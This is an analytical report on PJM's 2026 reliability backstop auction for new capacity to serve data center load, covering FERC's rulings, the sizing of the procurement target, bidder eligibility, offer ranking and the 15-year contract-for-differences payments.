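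The board had received thirteen letters on these plans, many from state officials. The writers included governors, legislators, consumer advocates, and the utility regulators of Ohio and West Virginia. Virginia's regulator sent a joint letter with the Data Center Coalition, a trade group for the industry that would pay under the plans.

PJM filed the auction proposal with FERC on 31 July, the American Public Power Association reported, and FERC opened docket ER26-3380. PJM planned to take offers from 30 September to 21 October if FERC accepted the filing without changes. It wanted the rules to take effect on 29 September, 60 days after the filing, which was one day before bidding would open and two days before the month named in the Statement ran out. PJM (2026) prepared as though FERC would agree, and by late August had drafted a guide for bidders that described a process running from September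 through December.

### FERC's order of 29 September

FERC ruled on the day PJM had wanted its rules to take effect. It accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months, the longest the law allows. It also ordered a paper hearing, in which the parties argue in writing instead of calling witnesses. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* lists the three issues for the hearing:

- how PJM would divide the cost of the auction
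- the collateral that load-serving entities would have to post
- what companies would owe if they left PJM

On the last point, Troutman Energy Report refers to transmission owners leaving, whereas PJM describes the issue as load-serving entities leaving.

FERC also opened a section 206 proceeding, which allowed it to replace the disputed provisions with its own if it found PJM's unreasonable. The hearing alone would have given it little power to do so. But it encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new section 205 proposal that addressed FERC's concerns. That would let PJM keep control of the design, and would probably be quicker than arguing over three issues in writing and waiting for FERC to settle them.

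PJM said FERC had "largely accepted" its proposal, while Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, called the order a partial approval that centered on concerns about cost allocation. Both descriptions are fair. FERC left the auction's basic structure out of the hearing, including the plan for PJM to buy new capacity centrally for terms of up to 15 years. But PJM could not sensibly ask developers for bids until it was settled who would pay them.

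The headline of Howland's article refers to Swett's public criticism of PJM, in which she used the word "mess". Her frustration had some basis, because the board had settled on a design only at the end of July and PJM's schedule required FERC to accept every part of it at once. FERC also contributed to the outcome. Its commissioners had pressed PJM in April to abandon a March 2027 auction, and the suspension they ordered in September runs until about 1 March 2027.

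On 8 October, the administration sided with FERC in *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), which urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure needed to serve them.

PJM's companion plan fared worse at FERC, which ruled on it on 9 October. FERC accepted the registry and PJM's definition of a large load but rejected the Interim Resource Adequacy Service and related terms for data centers that bring their own new capacity. It found that some of the rejected terms appeared to lie outside its jurisdiction and that PJM had not shown the others to be reasonable and free of undue discrimination. In *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, Howland (2026) described the jurisdictional problem as an intrusion on state authority. Rosner agreed with the decision and wrote separately.

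PJM's board had designed the auction to cover the existing shortfall and the curtailment plan to stop new data centers from creating another. In its two decisions, FERC accepted much of the auction but rejected most of the curtailment plan, which left PJM in an awkward position. The surviving registry still helps with the auction, because PJM needs reliable figures on large loads to divide the cost.

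### The amended filing

PJM took up FERC's invitation, reviewed a revised plan with its members on 22 October and filed it a week later. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), the main changes concern cost division, collateral and departures from PJM, the three issues that FERC had set for the hearing. Among other, smaller changes, PJM withdrew an exemption for certain municipal utilities and cooperatives and gave bidders more time to correct defects in their offers.

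The filing moves the whole calendar back by about five months:

| Step | July filing | October filing |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding opens | 30 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Bidding closes | 21 October 2026 | 28 March 2027 |
| PJM completes its selection | 2 December 2026 | 28 April 2027 |
| PJM announces results | Before the annual auction for 2029/2030 | 10 May 2027 |

Electric distributors have to report their new large loads before bidding opens. PJM will set the final procurement target on 28 April, a month after bidding closes, so developers will bid without knowing exactly how much PJM will buy. Analysts at Jefferies think the target may fall as low as 630 MW, far below the 6,831 MW shortfall, because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

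The delay also changes the order of PJM's auctions. PJM had meant to announce the backstop results before the annual auction for 2029/2030. But in its April plan, PJM assumed it would hold that annual auction by March 2027. If that schedule still holds, PJM will have to run one more annual auction without knowing how much new capacity the backstop will provide.

PJM's schedule is otherwise close to the one it proposed in April, with private negotiations first and a central purchase starting in March 2027. Data centers have regained most of the time they lost in May for signing their own contracts.

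FERC still has to rule on the amended filing. Troutman Energy Report lists FERC orders up to 19 November, and none concerns the filing. The usual 60-day period for a ruling ends on 28 December, but FERC could take longer if it asks PJM for more information or if PJM requested a later effective date. If FERC rejected the amendments, the July rules would presumably take effect when their suspension ends around 1 March, but who pays would still be unresolved.

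## How much capacity the auction would buy

PJM plans to buy enough new capacity to cover the 6,831 MW shortfall from its July 2026 annual auction, minus any new supply that others have already arranged. It could end up buying far less, because utilities have since cut their forecasts of data center demand and PJM will recalculate the shortfall before choosing winners.

### From the shortfall to the target

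PJM sets one procurement target for the whole region, in accredited megawatts. The initial target is the July shortfall, which already accounts for the capacity of utilities outside the annual auction.

Those utilities supply themselves under an option called the Fixed Resource Requirement. PJM excludes them from the backstop auction as well, so they don't share its cost. Since they have to cover their own customers, the capacity gap is in the rest of PJM.

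PJM then subtracts three kinds of new supply, according to PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), which sets out the July version of the plan:

- new supply for which a buyer has signed a contract
- new plants that a state has approved in a utility's integrated resource plan, a long-term plan for meeting customers' demand
- large loads that have committed to demand-side participation, such as cutting their consumption when power is short

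These deductions keep PJM from buying capacity twice for the same demand. Suppose the forecast includes a 500 MW data center whose owner has signed a contract with a new power plant. PJM did not count that plant's capacity in July, so without a deduction it would buy capacity for a data center that has already arranged some of its own. A contract with an existing plant would not justify a deduction, because PJM has already counted that plant's capacity.

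The table shows the calculation with round numbers. In the last column, PJM has lowered its demand forecast, which reduces the requirement by 2%.

| Accredited MW | Original forecast | Lower forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability requirement | 150,000 | 147,000 |
| Bought in the annual auction | −132,000 | −132,000 |
| Held by self-supplying utilities | −11,000 | −11,000 |
| **Initial target** | **7,000** | **4,000** |
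| Signed contracts for new supply | −1,500 | −1,500 |
| State-approved utility plants | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Demand-side commitments | −500 | −500 |
| **Final target** | **4,000** | **1,000** |

The 2% cut in the requirement reduces the final target by three quarters. The target is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small change in the forecast changes it a lot. With PJM's actual figures, a 1% change in the requirement moves the target by about 1,560 MW, almost a quarter of the original shortfall.

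This has mattered more since October. The July version started from the auction result, which only new supply and opt-outs could lower. PJM Inside Lines reported that PJM now intends to recalculate the shortfall itself with updated information because the backstop auction will take place five months later than planned.

### Opting out

The July version let some municipal utilities and cooperatives opt out if the state did not regulate their rates. They had to document that they could not pass the auction's cost on to the data centers in their forecasts. They also needed written support from the governor, the data center, and the body that regulates their retail rates. PJM would then have subtracted the data center's demand from both the utility's share and the regional target.

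PJM removed this opt-out in October. The opt-out had a serious weakness because the data center would still have connected to the grid. If a city-owned utility had opted out on behalf of a 300 MW data center, PJM would have bought 300 MW less, but the region would have needed just as much power. Without the opt-out, though, a small utility that cannot bill its one data center for the auction may have to bill its other customers, which is the problem that prompted the opt-out.

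PJM kept an opt-out for areas that meet their capacity needs through peak-shaving programs written into state law. Customers in these programs cut their consumption when demand is highest, so PJM can lower the forecast for their area. This deduction is more defensible because the programs actually reduce the need for capacity. But the October version requires a peak-shaving plan to last only five years, a third of the longest commitment PJM will offer power plants. If an area dropped its program in year six, its demand would return, and PJM would not have bought capacity to meet it.

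### From 14.9 GW to 630 MW

Estimates of the target have fallen by more than 95% since April, partly because PJM changed what it was measuring.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Source of the figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 14.9 GW | PJM | Growth in large-load demand from 2026 to 2029 |
| May | About 9 GW | Jefferies estimate | Expected shortfall in the next annual auction |
| July | 6,831 MW | PJM | Actual shortfall in that auction |
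| November | As little as 630 MW | Jefferies estimate | Target after utilities lowered their forecasts |

In April, PJM subtracted its forecast of large-load demand for summer 2026 from its forecast for summer 2029. It stopped at 2029 because later years were too uncertain. Electric distributors would have set the final amount. They could have lowered it for data centers that had private contracts or were willing to have their power cut off, or raised it for data centers that PJM had missed and for growth among their other customers.

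That method measured new demand but not how much of it PJM could meet from other supply. If data centers added 15 GW of demand and PJM already had 5 GW to spare, the initial target would still have been 15 GW. When the board moved the auction forward in May, it also decided to buy only the shortfall left by the next annual auction. Jefferies analysts thought this would probably reduce the target to roughly 9 GW, Utility Dive reported. The actual shortfall was about 2 GW smaller.

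The target is also smaller because the auction is meant to cover only part of the shortfall. Buying 6,831 MW would cover about an eighth of what PJM projected in April for the next decade, and PJM is relying mainly on private contracts and its regular capacity market for the rest.

Jefferies analysts cited by Howland say the drop to 630 MW came after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts. That figure is the low end of what the analysts think possible, and PJM has not adopted it. If lower forecasts account for the whole change, PJM's requirement would have to fall by about 6,200 MW. Each megawatt of forecast peak adds about 0.94 MW to the requirement, so the forecast peak would have to fall by about 6,600 MW, or 4%. A 4% revision is plausible, but it would eliminate most of an auction that PJM, FERC and the White House have treated as urgent all year.

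In January, before the July auction, PJM had already lowered its forecast of the 2028 summer peak by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%, POWER Magazine reported. Jefferies interpreted that cut as a sign that projects were running late, "NOT weakness in demand", according to Utility Dive. If the latest cuts also reflect delays, PJM will still face the shortfall, but in a later year.

### How PJM forecasts data center demand

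A power plant has to apply to PJM to connect, but a data center applies to its local utility. PJM has no queue for large customers and depends on what utilities report, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains. PJM asks utilities for their figures every July, reviews them in the fall and normally publishes a new forecast in January. In September 2026, twelve utilities presented requests for the 2027 forecast.

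PJM reviews the requests rather than accepting them as submitted. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes the review for the forecast that PJM later used in the July auction. PJM first sorted projects into "firm" and "non-firm". A firm project has a commitment such as a service agreement with the utility or a construction contract. Only firm projects can affect the capacity auction.

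Data centers rarely use all the power they request, so PJM then assumed that each would use 70% of its requested capacity and take at least three years to reach that level, unless a utility had evidence for a different figure. A firm 1,000 MW project would therefore add 700 MW once fully running. After one year, it would add about 230 MW if its demand grew evenly.

For most utilities, PJM counted no demand from non-firm projects before 2030 and at most half of it afterward. It cut many of the later figures further to fit national projections. PJM's region had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025, and PJM concluded that national trends could support up to about 30 GW of growth there by 2030, far less than the non-firm requests.

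Utilities still had a lot of discretion. Exelon's utilities, including ComEd, assumed that data centers would take five or eight years to reach full demand. NOVEC, a cooperative in Northern Virginia, assumed an average of four. If demand grew evenly, a 1,000 MW project would add 350 MW after two years in NOVEC's forecast but only 175 MW in an Exelon forecast that used eight years. In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents residential customers, complained to PJM that utilities used "widely varying standards" to decide which projects to include. It also said that outsiders could not see critical details of even the stricter approaches.

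### Speculative and duplicate requests

Asking a utility for power is much cheaper than building a data center, so many requests never lead to one. An opinion column in RTO Insider describes speculators who buy land, request a grid connection and hope to sell the project to someone else. Both speculators and real developers apply to several utilities in different states. If a developer wants one 500 MW site and applies in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia, the three utilities could report 1,500 MW in total, and none could easily tell that at least two of the sites would never be built.

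PJM executives have warned that utilities' demand forecasts have become irrationally high, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. Even after cutting its own forecast in January, PJM expected peak demand to grow 17% by 2030.

Duplicates probably distort PJM's long-range forecasts more than they distort the backstop target. A developer comparing three sites is unlikely to sign a binding agreement for all of them, and projects without an agreement do not count toward the capacity auction. PJM's *2026 Load Report* (2026) attributes its lower large-load figures for the next few years to the distinction between firm and non-firm projects. For the backstop auction, the greater uncertainty is when projects with signed agreements will open and how much power they will use.

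The little evidence so far does not suggest that PJM overestimates near-term demand. PJM (2026) compared its 2025 forecast with large-load demand in July 2025. In Dominion's zone in Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centers used 5,563 MW, compared with a forecast of 4,970 MW. Across the four zones with published figures for both, demand was about 8% above the forecast. But PJM had made that forecast only months earlier, and most of the data centers were already running. Demand in 2028 is much harder to predict. One participant in PJM's *LAS Stakeholder Feedback Poll* (2026) noted that the steep growth forecast after 2027 "has no actuals to check against yet".

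PJM tightened its review in 2026. The revised *Manual 19* (2026), PJM's forecasting rulebook, requires utilities to ask customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere. If a customer makes requests at three equal sites but wants only one, PJM would normally count a third of the total. If the utility knows a request may be a duplicate but does not report the number of sites and megawatts involved, PJM removes the request. Utilities also have to provide details of each project and give state regulators a chance to comment.

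PJM also hired Charles River Associates, which is already matching data centers with power plant developers, to make an independent forecast with a range of uncertainty. If a utility's figure is within the range, PJM averages it with the consultant's. If it is above the range, PJM discards it. If it is below the range, PJM uses the consultant's figure unless the utility chooses to keep its own.

That last rule made sense when inflated requests were the main concern, but it is less suitable now that utilities may have a reason to report too little. Under the October plan, PJM would divide the auction's cost according to the growth in firm large loads that distributors report, so a distributor that reported less growth would pay a smaller share. In April, the consultancy Ascend Analytics predicted in *Key Implications of PJM's Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* that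 forecasts might become more conservative "once these financial commitments carry real costs", and that PJM might buy much less as a result.

The recent cuts fit that prediction, but they do not prove that utilities are underreporting. A utility that has to pay for its forecast has good reason to leave out both projects it never believed in and projects that are likely but not certain. PJM will not be able to tell which kind the utilities cut until it sees whether the data centers open.

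### The Large Load Registry

The Large Load Registry, which FERC accepted in October, is meant to let PJM check these forecasts against a list of actual customers. It would cover new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and record their location, their service area and whether they have their own power supply, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. The American Public Power Association says it would also include existing large loads.

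With a shared list, PJM can check whether several utilities have reported the same project, which no utility can do alone. It can also see which data centers have arranged new supply, and so calculate the deductions from the target. PJM would publish some of the information, subject to confidentiality rules, according to GridBeyond's *PJM Board directs FERC filing on reliability backstop procurement and interim resource adequacy*.

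The registry should help most with duplicates, but it will do less to reduce uncertainty about firm projects. A data center can have a real site, a signed agreement and an accurate entry in the registry, and still open two years late or use half the power it requested.

### Buying too much or too little

If PJM buys too much capacity, customers will pay for the excess for up to 15 years. PJM has set a limit of $555 per MW-day on the average price it will pay. At that price, 1,000 MW of unneeded capacity would cost about $203 million a year. The plants would earn some of this in the annual auction, and customers would pay the difference. With an auction price of $325, the difference would be $84 million a year. If weak demand lowered the price to $100, it would be $166 million. The contracts would therefore cost customers the most when demand was weak, although a surplus would also lower the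 price of the rest of their capacity.

If PJM buys too little, the region will have a greater risk of blackouts. On the evening of 2 July 2026, the day of PJM's record demand, conditions "nearly compelled" PJM to call on backup generators under an emergency federal order, according to DOE's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026). PJM had met its reliability standard for that delivery year, but it has not done so for 2028/2029.

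In theory, buying too little capacity is easier to correct than buying too much, because PJM can buy more in later annual auctions and data centers can keep signing their own contracts. But if PJM discovers in 2028 that the lower forecasts were wrong, a plant ordered that year might not open until 2033. Buying too little is also riskier now that FERC has rejected the curtailment plan, because PJM has no approved rule for cutting off new data centers before households.

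The choice of year also makes the target look too low. PJM sizes the purchase by the shortfall for 2028/2029, but winning plants can open as late as June 2032, and PJM forecasts much higher demand by then. Unless the data center boom fades, some capacity that looks unnecessary for 2028 would be useful by the time it was built. If the boom is merely delayed, buying only 630 MW, roughly the capacity of one large gas plant, would be a mistake.

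Consumer advocates are more worried about customers paying for data centers that do not appear. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast* that, in November, state ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor urged PJM to delay the annual auction planned for December until it had removed data centers from the forecast. PJM expects to publish its 2027 forecast in January, before bidding opens in the backstop auction.

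## Who can sell and how offers are chosen

Anyone who can add new capacity to PJM's grid by 1 June 2032 can bid in the backstop auction, whatever the technology. A battery, or a group of factories that agree to cut their consumption, can compete with a gas plant. PJM rejects projects that look unlikely to open on time. From the rest, it favors those that can start soonest and, among projects starting in the same year, the cheapest.

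PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026), written in August, gives the fullest account of these rules. Most of them will probably stay in place, because PJM changed only a few details in October and FERC's hearing is about other matters. Duwve (2026) lists the three issues FERC set for the hearing, and none concerns who can bid or how PJM chooses offers.

### What counts as new capacity

To sell in the auction, a power plant or battery must add installed capacity and raise the maximum output its site can deliver to the grid. It also needs capacity interconnection rights, which entitle it to inject a given amount of power as capacity. The developer can obtain new rights or take over those of a plant that had closed or announced its closure by 10 April 2026. For example, a developer could build a gas plant beside a closed coal plant and use the old plant's rights. The cutoff date, six days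 before PJM published its first full proposal, presumably stops owners from closing plants to profit from the auction.

Expansions of existing plants qualify, but only for the megawatts they add. Closed plants qualify if their owners rebuild them. In June, PJM ruled out delayed retirements, renewed licenses, fuel switching and plants that stay open under emergency federal orders. These can keep existing capacity on the grid, but PJM wanted additional capacity.

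PJM also excluded projects that use "surplus" interconnection service, in which a new unit shares an existing plant's connection. A battery added to a solar farm this way might connect quickly, but it would not raise the site's maximum output. PJM does reduce the procurement target for such a battery if a data center contracts for it privately.

The capacity must also be uncommitted when bidding opens. If a developer told PJM that a project would take part in the July 2026 annual auction, the project must have been offered there and lost. Otherwise, a developer could have held a plant back in July, increased the shortfall, and then sold its capacity into the backstop auction for 15 years.

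The five-month delay has complicated this rule, because the annual auction for 2029/2030, due in December, now comes before the backstop auction. If PJM keeps the August wording and the December date, a new plant that wins a one-year commitment in December will be barred from bidding for a long one, so its developer would be better off losing the December auction.

### Batteries, demand response and small resources

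Sellers bid in accredited megawatts and can offer a different amount for each delivery year. At the 62% rating that eight-hour batteries had for 2026/2027, a 200 MW battery would be accredited for 124 MW. PJM lets a seller offer up to 120% of the highest preliminary rating for its type of resource between 2028 and 2043. If the rating stayed at 62%, the same battery could offer about 149 MW. The seller bears the risk that the actual rating is too low to cover its offer.

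Demand response must come from sites that have never provided it to PJM, unless the customer has invested in new generation or storage there. Aggregations of distributed energy resources can also take part in the auction. These resources are small generators and batteries, often on customers' premises, that a company manages as a group.

In both cases the seller must identify the sites and show contracts with them for the full term. PJM's August draft requires signed agreements for "a substantial majority" of the megawatts at the time of the offer. This would be hard for a company that pays supermarkets to turn down their refrigeration, because it would have to sign up stores for 15 years before knowing whether it had won. It would be much easier for a data center operator offering its own flexibility. PJM dropped a June requirement that these sellers show a record of past performance, which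 would have been a barrier to newcomers.

### No special place in the queue

The White House and the governors had asked PJM to speed winning projects through its connection studies. PJM's board declined, and PJM said in its July decision that it would create no "special" interconnection track, so winners must go through the standard process. A project can bid before starting that process, but winning does not guarantee it a connection by the date it promised.

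The developer also has to pay for any grid upgrades the studies require, and cannot raise its price afterward. If it includes $20 million for upgrades in its offer and PJM's studies later put the cost at $60 million, it has to absorb the extra $40 million. Developers whose projects have finished their studies already know this cost. The others have to estimate it, and careful bidders will estimate high.

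### The pass-or-fail screen

PJM and Charles River Associates check each offer for evidence that the project can open on time. Plants and batteries need:

- a construction schedule, backed by a PJM study or an independent engineer's report
- control of the site
- plans for financing and permits
- evidence of equipment procurement
- a builder that has completed a comparable project in the last ten years, or five years for storage

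A gas plant also needs evidence of pipeline capacity. Projects outside PJM can bid if they have firm transmission to its border and PJM can treat them as part of its own system.

PJM asks for stronger evidence from projects that promise to open sooner. The examples below come from PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026), a presentation to members.

| Evidence | Starting in 2029/2030 or earlier | Starting in 2030/2031 or later |
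|---|---|---|
| Financing | Commitment letters or signed term sheets | Letters appointing lenders, or advanced proposals |
| Major equipment | Signed orders, reservations or invoices | Reservation with the deposit still pending |
| Gas supply | Signed pipeline agreements | Notice or attestation of a pipeline expansion |
| Permits | Applications filed | Strategy and timeline for filing |

Sellers must also post collateral equal to 20% of the first three years' offered revenue. For an offer of 100 MW at $400 per MW-day, the collateral is $8.76 million. PJM returns the collateral to sellers whose offers it does not select.

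The August draft gave sellers five days to supply missing documents but allowed no corrections after bidding closed. In October, PJM extended the correction period past the close of bidding and limited the site-control requirement to projects it was not already studying, according to PJM Inside Lines. Both changes should let more projects qualify.

### Ranking by year, then by price

PJM ranks the surviving offers by the first full delivery year in which they can provide capacity. A plant that opens in July 2029 ranks with the 2030/2031 group, a year behind one that opens that May. Each unit needs its own offer, so a developer can't improve a late gas turbine's rank by combining it with an early battery.

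Within each year, PJM ranks offers by levelized cost, a single price that summarizes all the years of an offer:

Levelized cost = present value of (price × megawatts) ÷ present value of megawatts

PJM discounts future years at 9.5% a year, so early years count for more. In one of PJM's examples, a seller asks for $91 per MW-day at first and $110 by the end, which gives a levelized cost of about $101.

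Ranking by year can be expensive. Suppose PJM needs 900 MW, receives the three offers below, and can buy part of an offer.

| Offer | First delivery year | Price per MW-day | Bought if earliest first | Bought if cheapest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 300 MW | 2028/2029 | $600 | 300 MW | 0 MW |
| B: 400 MW | 2029/2030 | $450 | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| C: 500 MW | 2030/2031 | $400 | 200 MW | 500 MW |
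| Average price | | | $489 | $422 |

Choosing the earliest offers gives the region an extra 300 MW for two years. From 2030/2031 onward, either method provides 900 MW, but A's higher price lasts for the whole term. Through 2042/2043, the earliest-first choice costs about $416 million more, before subtracting what the plants earn in the annual auction. About $131 million of that pays for the two years of extra capacity. Customers pay the other $285 million over the following 13 years because A was chosen over cheaper capacity from C.

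PJM justifies the order on the grounds that the shortfall begins in 2028. That is a good reason if the region is short by nearly 7,000 MW, but a weaker one if lower forecasts have removed most of the early shortfall and moved the need into the 2030s, when the slower, cheaper plant would also be open.

### The $555 limit

The board capped the weighted average levelized cost of all the offers PJM selects at $555 per MW-day. The figure comes from the annual auction's demand curve for 2028/2029. It is the most PJM would have paid that year without the price collar, and 71% above the $325 cap that applied instead.

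A single offer can exceed $555 if cheaper ones keep the average within the limit. PJM goes through the ranking and skips any offer that would push the average above the limit. Each time it accepts an offer, it returns to the top of the list and reconsiders the ones it skipped. In the example above, PJM would first skip A, because the average would be $600. It would accept B, then go back and accept A, since the two together average $514.

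PJM's own example for members shows that it can accept an offer at three times the limit. The example has a limit of $100 and a target of 6,800 MW. PJM first skips a 400 MW offer at $200, then accepts it after buying 2,000 MW at $50 from a project that would start a year later. The last offer it accepts is 150 MW at $300, which still leaves the overall average at $93.

PJM stops accepting offers once those it has accepted reach the target in any delivery year up to 2032/2033. In PJM's example, accepted offers total 3,900 MW for 2028/2029 and do not reach 6,800 MW until 2030/2031. The auction can therefore meet its target and still leave much of the 2028/2029 shortfall uncovered. PJM can also buy less than the target if it runs out of acceptable offers.

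The actual rules differ from the 900 MW example. PJM weights the average by discounted megawatts over the whole term, which gives early offers more influence and would change the two averages to about $496 and $424. More importantly, PJM must take each offer whole or not at all. After accepting A and B, PJM would need 200 MW more, but C is 500 MW. Buying all three would provide 1,200 MW, a third more than PJM wanted. B and C together would provide exactly 900 MW for much less money, but without the early capacity.

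In June, PJM planned to fall short of the target rather than exceed it. The August draft lets PJM exceed it if that "provides greater economic efficiency" than the alternatives. PJM did not define the phrase, so a bidder in A's position cannot tell whether PJM would buy all three offers or drop A. This matters more when the target is smaller, because a single offer could then exceed it.

The limit may also be too low for some of the plants the White House had in mind. Payments at the $555 limit for 15 years have a present value of about $1,240 per kilowatt of installed plant, using PJM's discount rate and fleet-average accreditation. If the plant cost $3,000 per kilowatt to build, the owner would have to recover the rest from energy sales and any earnings after 2043.

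### What the ranking favors

The ranking favors projects that are quick to build and already have permission to connect. PJM expects to announce the winners on 10 May 2027, less than 13 months before the 2028/2029 delivery year begins. Few large power plants could start from scratch and be ready by then. Batteries, small expansions of existing plants, and demand response have a better chance. According to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*, batteries are likely to have "a significant advantage" because they are among the quickest resources to build.

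A gas plant's opening date depends on when its turbines arrive. A developer who waited for the auction result before starting would open about three weeks before the June 2032 deadline, based on Viswanath's five-year estimate, and would have its commitment cut to 11 years. Developers who reserved turbines long ago can promise earlier dates and will rank ahead of gas plants that open later, even if the earlier plants charge higher prices.

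At a 62% accreditation rating, a developer has to build about 161 MW of batteries to sell 100 MW of capacity, so each accredited megawatt costs 61% more than each installed one. This worsens a battery's rank only against projects that start in the same year. A battery ready for 2028/2029 ranks ahead of every gas plant that opens in 2030, however expensive the battery is, provided the average stays within the limit. The rating may also fall as more batteries are built to cover the same few hours, which would leave the battery's owner with less capacity to sell.

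Location has no effect on the ranking. The Natural Resources Defense Council objects that PJM could buy a plant in Ohio to serve a data center in Virginia and leave all customers to pay for the transmission lines between them. Its advocate Claire Lang-Ree told Energy-Storage.news that a location rule would give storage "a slight edge" because batteries can fit on more sites. PJM says it does not calculate local transmission limits 15 years ahead and its regular planning will deal with any bottlenecks, which addresses the engineering concern better than the objection about who pays.

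In June, PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), proposed a much stricter rule. It would have required new supply to be in the same local area as the data center and to match its demand hour by hour. A battery could hardly meet that standard alone, because data centers run day and night. The monitor's rule would have favored gas and nuclear plants, while PJM's favors whatever is ready first.

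### Bidding incentives

PJM pays each winner the price it offered, whereas the annual auction pays every winner the same price. In the 900 MW example, paying every seller A's price would cost $540,000 a day, compared with $440,000 if each receives its own bid. PJM also argued that a single price is most useful as a signal to future investors, which matters less in an auction it plans to hold only once.

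The saving is smaller than it looks because PJM expects sellers to bid the highest price they think will be accepted. Defenders of the single price have long warned of this. If C could build for $400 but expects PJM to accept offers up to $550, it has good reason to ask for more than $400. Its main risk is asking too much and losing to a cheaper project with the same starting year.

A published price cap gives bidders a number to aim for. In June, PJM's staff warned that a fixed cap "may skew the market" and private negotiations too. They proposed setting the cap at the average of all offers plus two standard deviations, but very high bids would have raised it. The board chose the fixed cap. Because it limits the average, a seller who bids $555 cannot be sure of winning.

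Sellers with early projects have the most room to raise their prices. In the example, A could ask for $695 instead of $600, and PJM would still accept it after B, because the two would average exactly $555. If B had asked for only $300, A could have asked for $895. An early seller can thus capture some of the savings from a cheaper, later seller. The main restraint on A is that it does not know B's price or PJM's final target.

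The ranking also gives developers a reason to promise dates they may miss. A seller that is a year late would owe 20% of its offered price for that year, which might seem a small charge for moving ahead of every project in the next group. The screen is the main protection, and it relies on PJM's judgment of what is credible.

PJM does not plan to test sellers for market power or limit individual offers, though it does both for existing plants in the annual auction. In June, it said that no seller can raise the price paid to all its other plants, because there is no common price. It also said that new projects don't have to bid, so a strict limit could keep sellers away.

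Both points are sound, but neither helps if few sellers compete. A company with one of only two or three projects ready for 2028/2029 can raise its offer even without a common price. Nearly 450 responses to PJM's request for information in the spring suggest wide interest, but they included buyers and regulators, and most of the buyers and sellers preferred private contracts. An offer in the auction is binding, and the seller cannot leave to sign a private deal until PJM has rejected it, so developers close to a deal with a data center may stay out. A smaller target would increase competition for each megawatt, but some sellers might then decide that preparing a bid is not worth the expense.

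The market monitor's *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026) aimed to use market forces "as much as possible" and to minimize planning choices by PJM. By that standard, PJM decides too much. It sets the quantity, puts speed ahead of price, and picks the $555 limit for buyers who might have chosen differently. A data center that could wait until 2030 for cheaper power cannot indicate that in the auction. But the monitor cared more about how data centers' costs and risks are assigned, which its *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) called "the most important criterion" for judging any plan.

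## The 15-year contract and what it pays

A developer that wins in the backstop auction gets a fixed price for its capacity until the end of May 2043. It still sells that capacity in PJM's ordinary auctions. If the market price is below the price it bid, PJM pays it the difference, and if the market price is higher, the developer returns the excess. This arrangement, called a contract for differences, protects the developer from changes in the price of capacity but not from most of the other risks of building and running a power plant.

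PJM laid out these terms in July and August 2026. According to PJM Inside Lines, the October filing still offers commitments of up to 15 years. The publication's list of amendments includes no change to the settlement method, the delay charge or the sellers' collateral.

### Fifteen years at most

The contract covers capacity only. PJM had considered an "all-in" contract that would also cover energy and ancillary services, which keep the grid stable from moment to moment. In May, PJM acknowledged that the all-in contract might give developers more certainty about their revenue. It chose the narrower contract because it was simpler to run and had less effect on PJM's other markets.

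The 15 years run from delivery year 2028/2029 to 2042/2043 for every winner, whenever its plant opens. A plant that starts in June 2032, the latest date PJM allows, gets 11 years. The table shows how much more it would have to charge to make up for the missing years. Each price in the last column is worth as much to the plant on its opening day as $500 per MW-day for 15 years, using PJM's 9.5% discount rate and ignoring anything the plant earns after 2043.

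| First delivery year | Years under contract | Equivalent price per MW-day |
|---|---|---|
| 2028/2029 | 15 | $500 |
| 2029/2030 | 14 | $517 |
| 2030/2031 | 13 | $537 |
| 2031/2032 | 12 | $560 |
| 2032/2033 | 11 | $589 |

A gas plant that has to wait for its turbines needs a contract price about 18% higher than an identical plant that could open in 2028. One June version of the plan would have ruled out the last two prices in the table, because PJM intended to reject any offer above $555. The July terms allow both because the limit now applies only to the average.

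The contract price does not rise automatically with inflation. A seller can bid a different price for each year to cover the inflation it expects, but it bears the loss if inflation turns out higher. At 2.5% inflation, a flat price of $500 would be worth about $354 in first-year dollars by the fifteenth year.

### The settlement formula

For each day of a delivery year, PJM calculates:

Top-up = (contract price − market price) × eligible megawatts

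If the result is negative, the plant repays that amount. The market price is the average price the plant received in PJM's ordinary capacity auctions for that year, weighted by the megawatts it sold in each. The eligible megawatts are the smallest of three amounts: what the plant committed in the backstop auction, what it sold in the ordinary auctions, and its accredited capacity that day.

Suppose a developer wins a contract for 500 MW of accredited capacity at $500 per MW-day, and the plant is running and has sold all 500 MW in an ordinary auction. It receives $91.25 million a year whatever the market price:

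| Market price per MW-day | Auction revenue | Top-up or repayment | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $175 | $31.94 million | +$59.31 million | $91.25 million |
| $325 | $59.31 million | +$31.94 million | $91.25 million |
| $500 | $91.25 million | 0 | $91.25 million |
| $600 | $109.50 million | −$18.25 million | $91.25 million |

At $325, the price in the July 2026 auction, the plant receives a top-up of about $31.9 million. At $600, it pays back about $18.3 million. The load-serving entities that share the backstop's cost pay the top-ups and receive the repayments. If one defaults, the others cover its share, so the plant's income does not depend on any single data center or utility staying in business.

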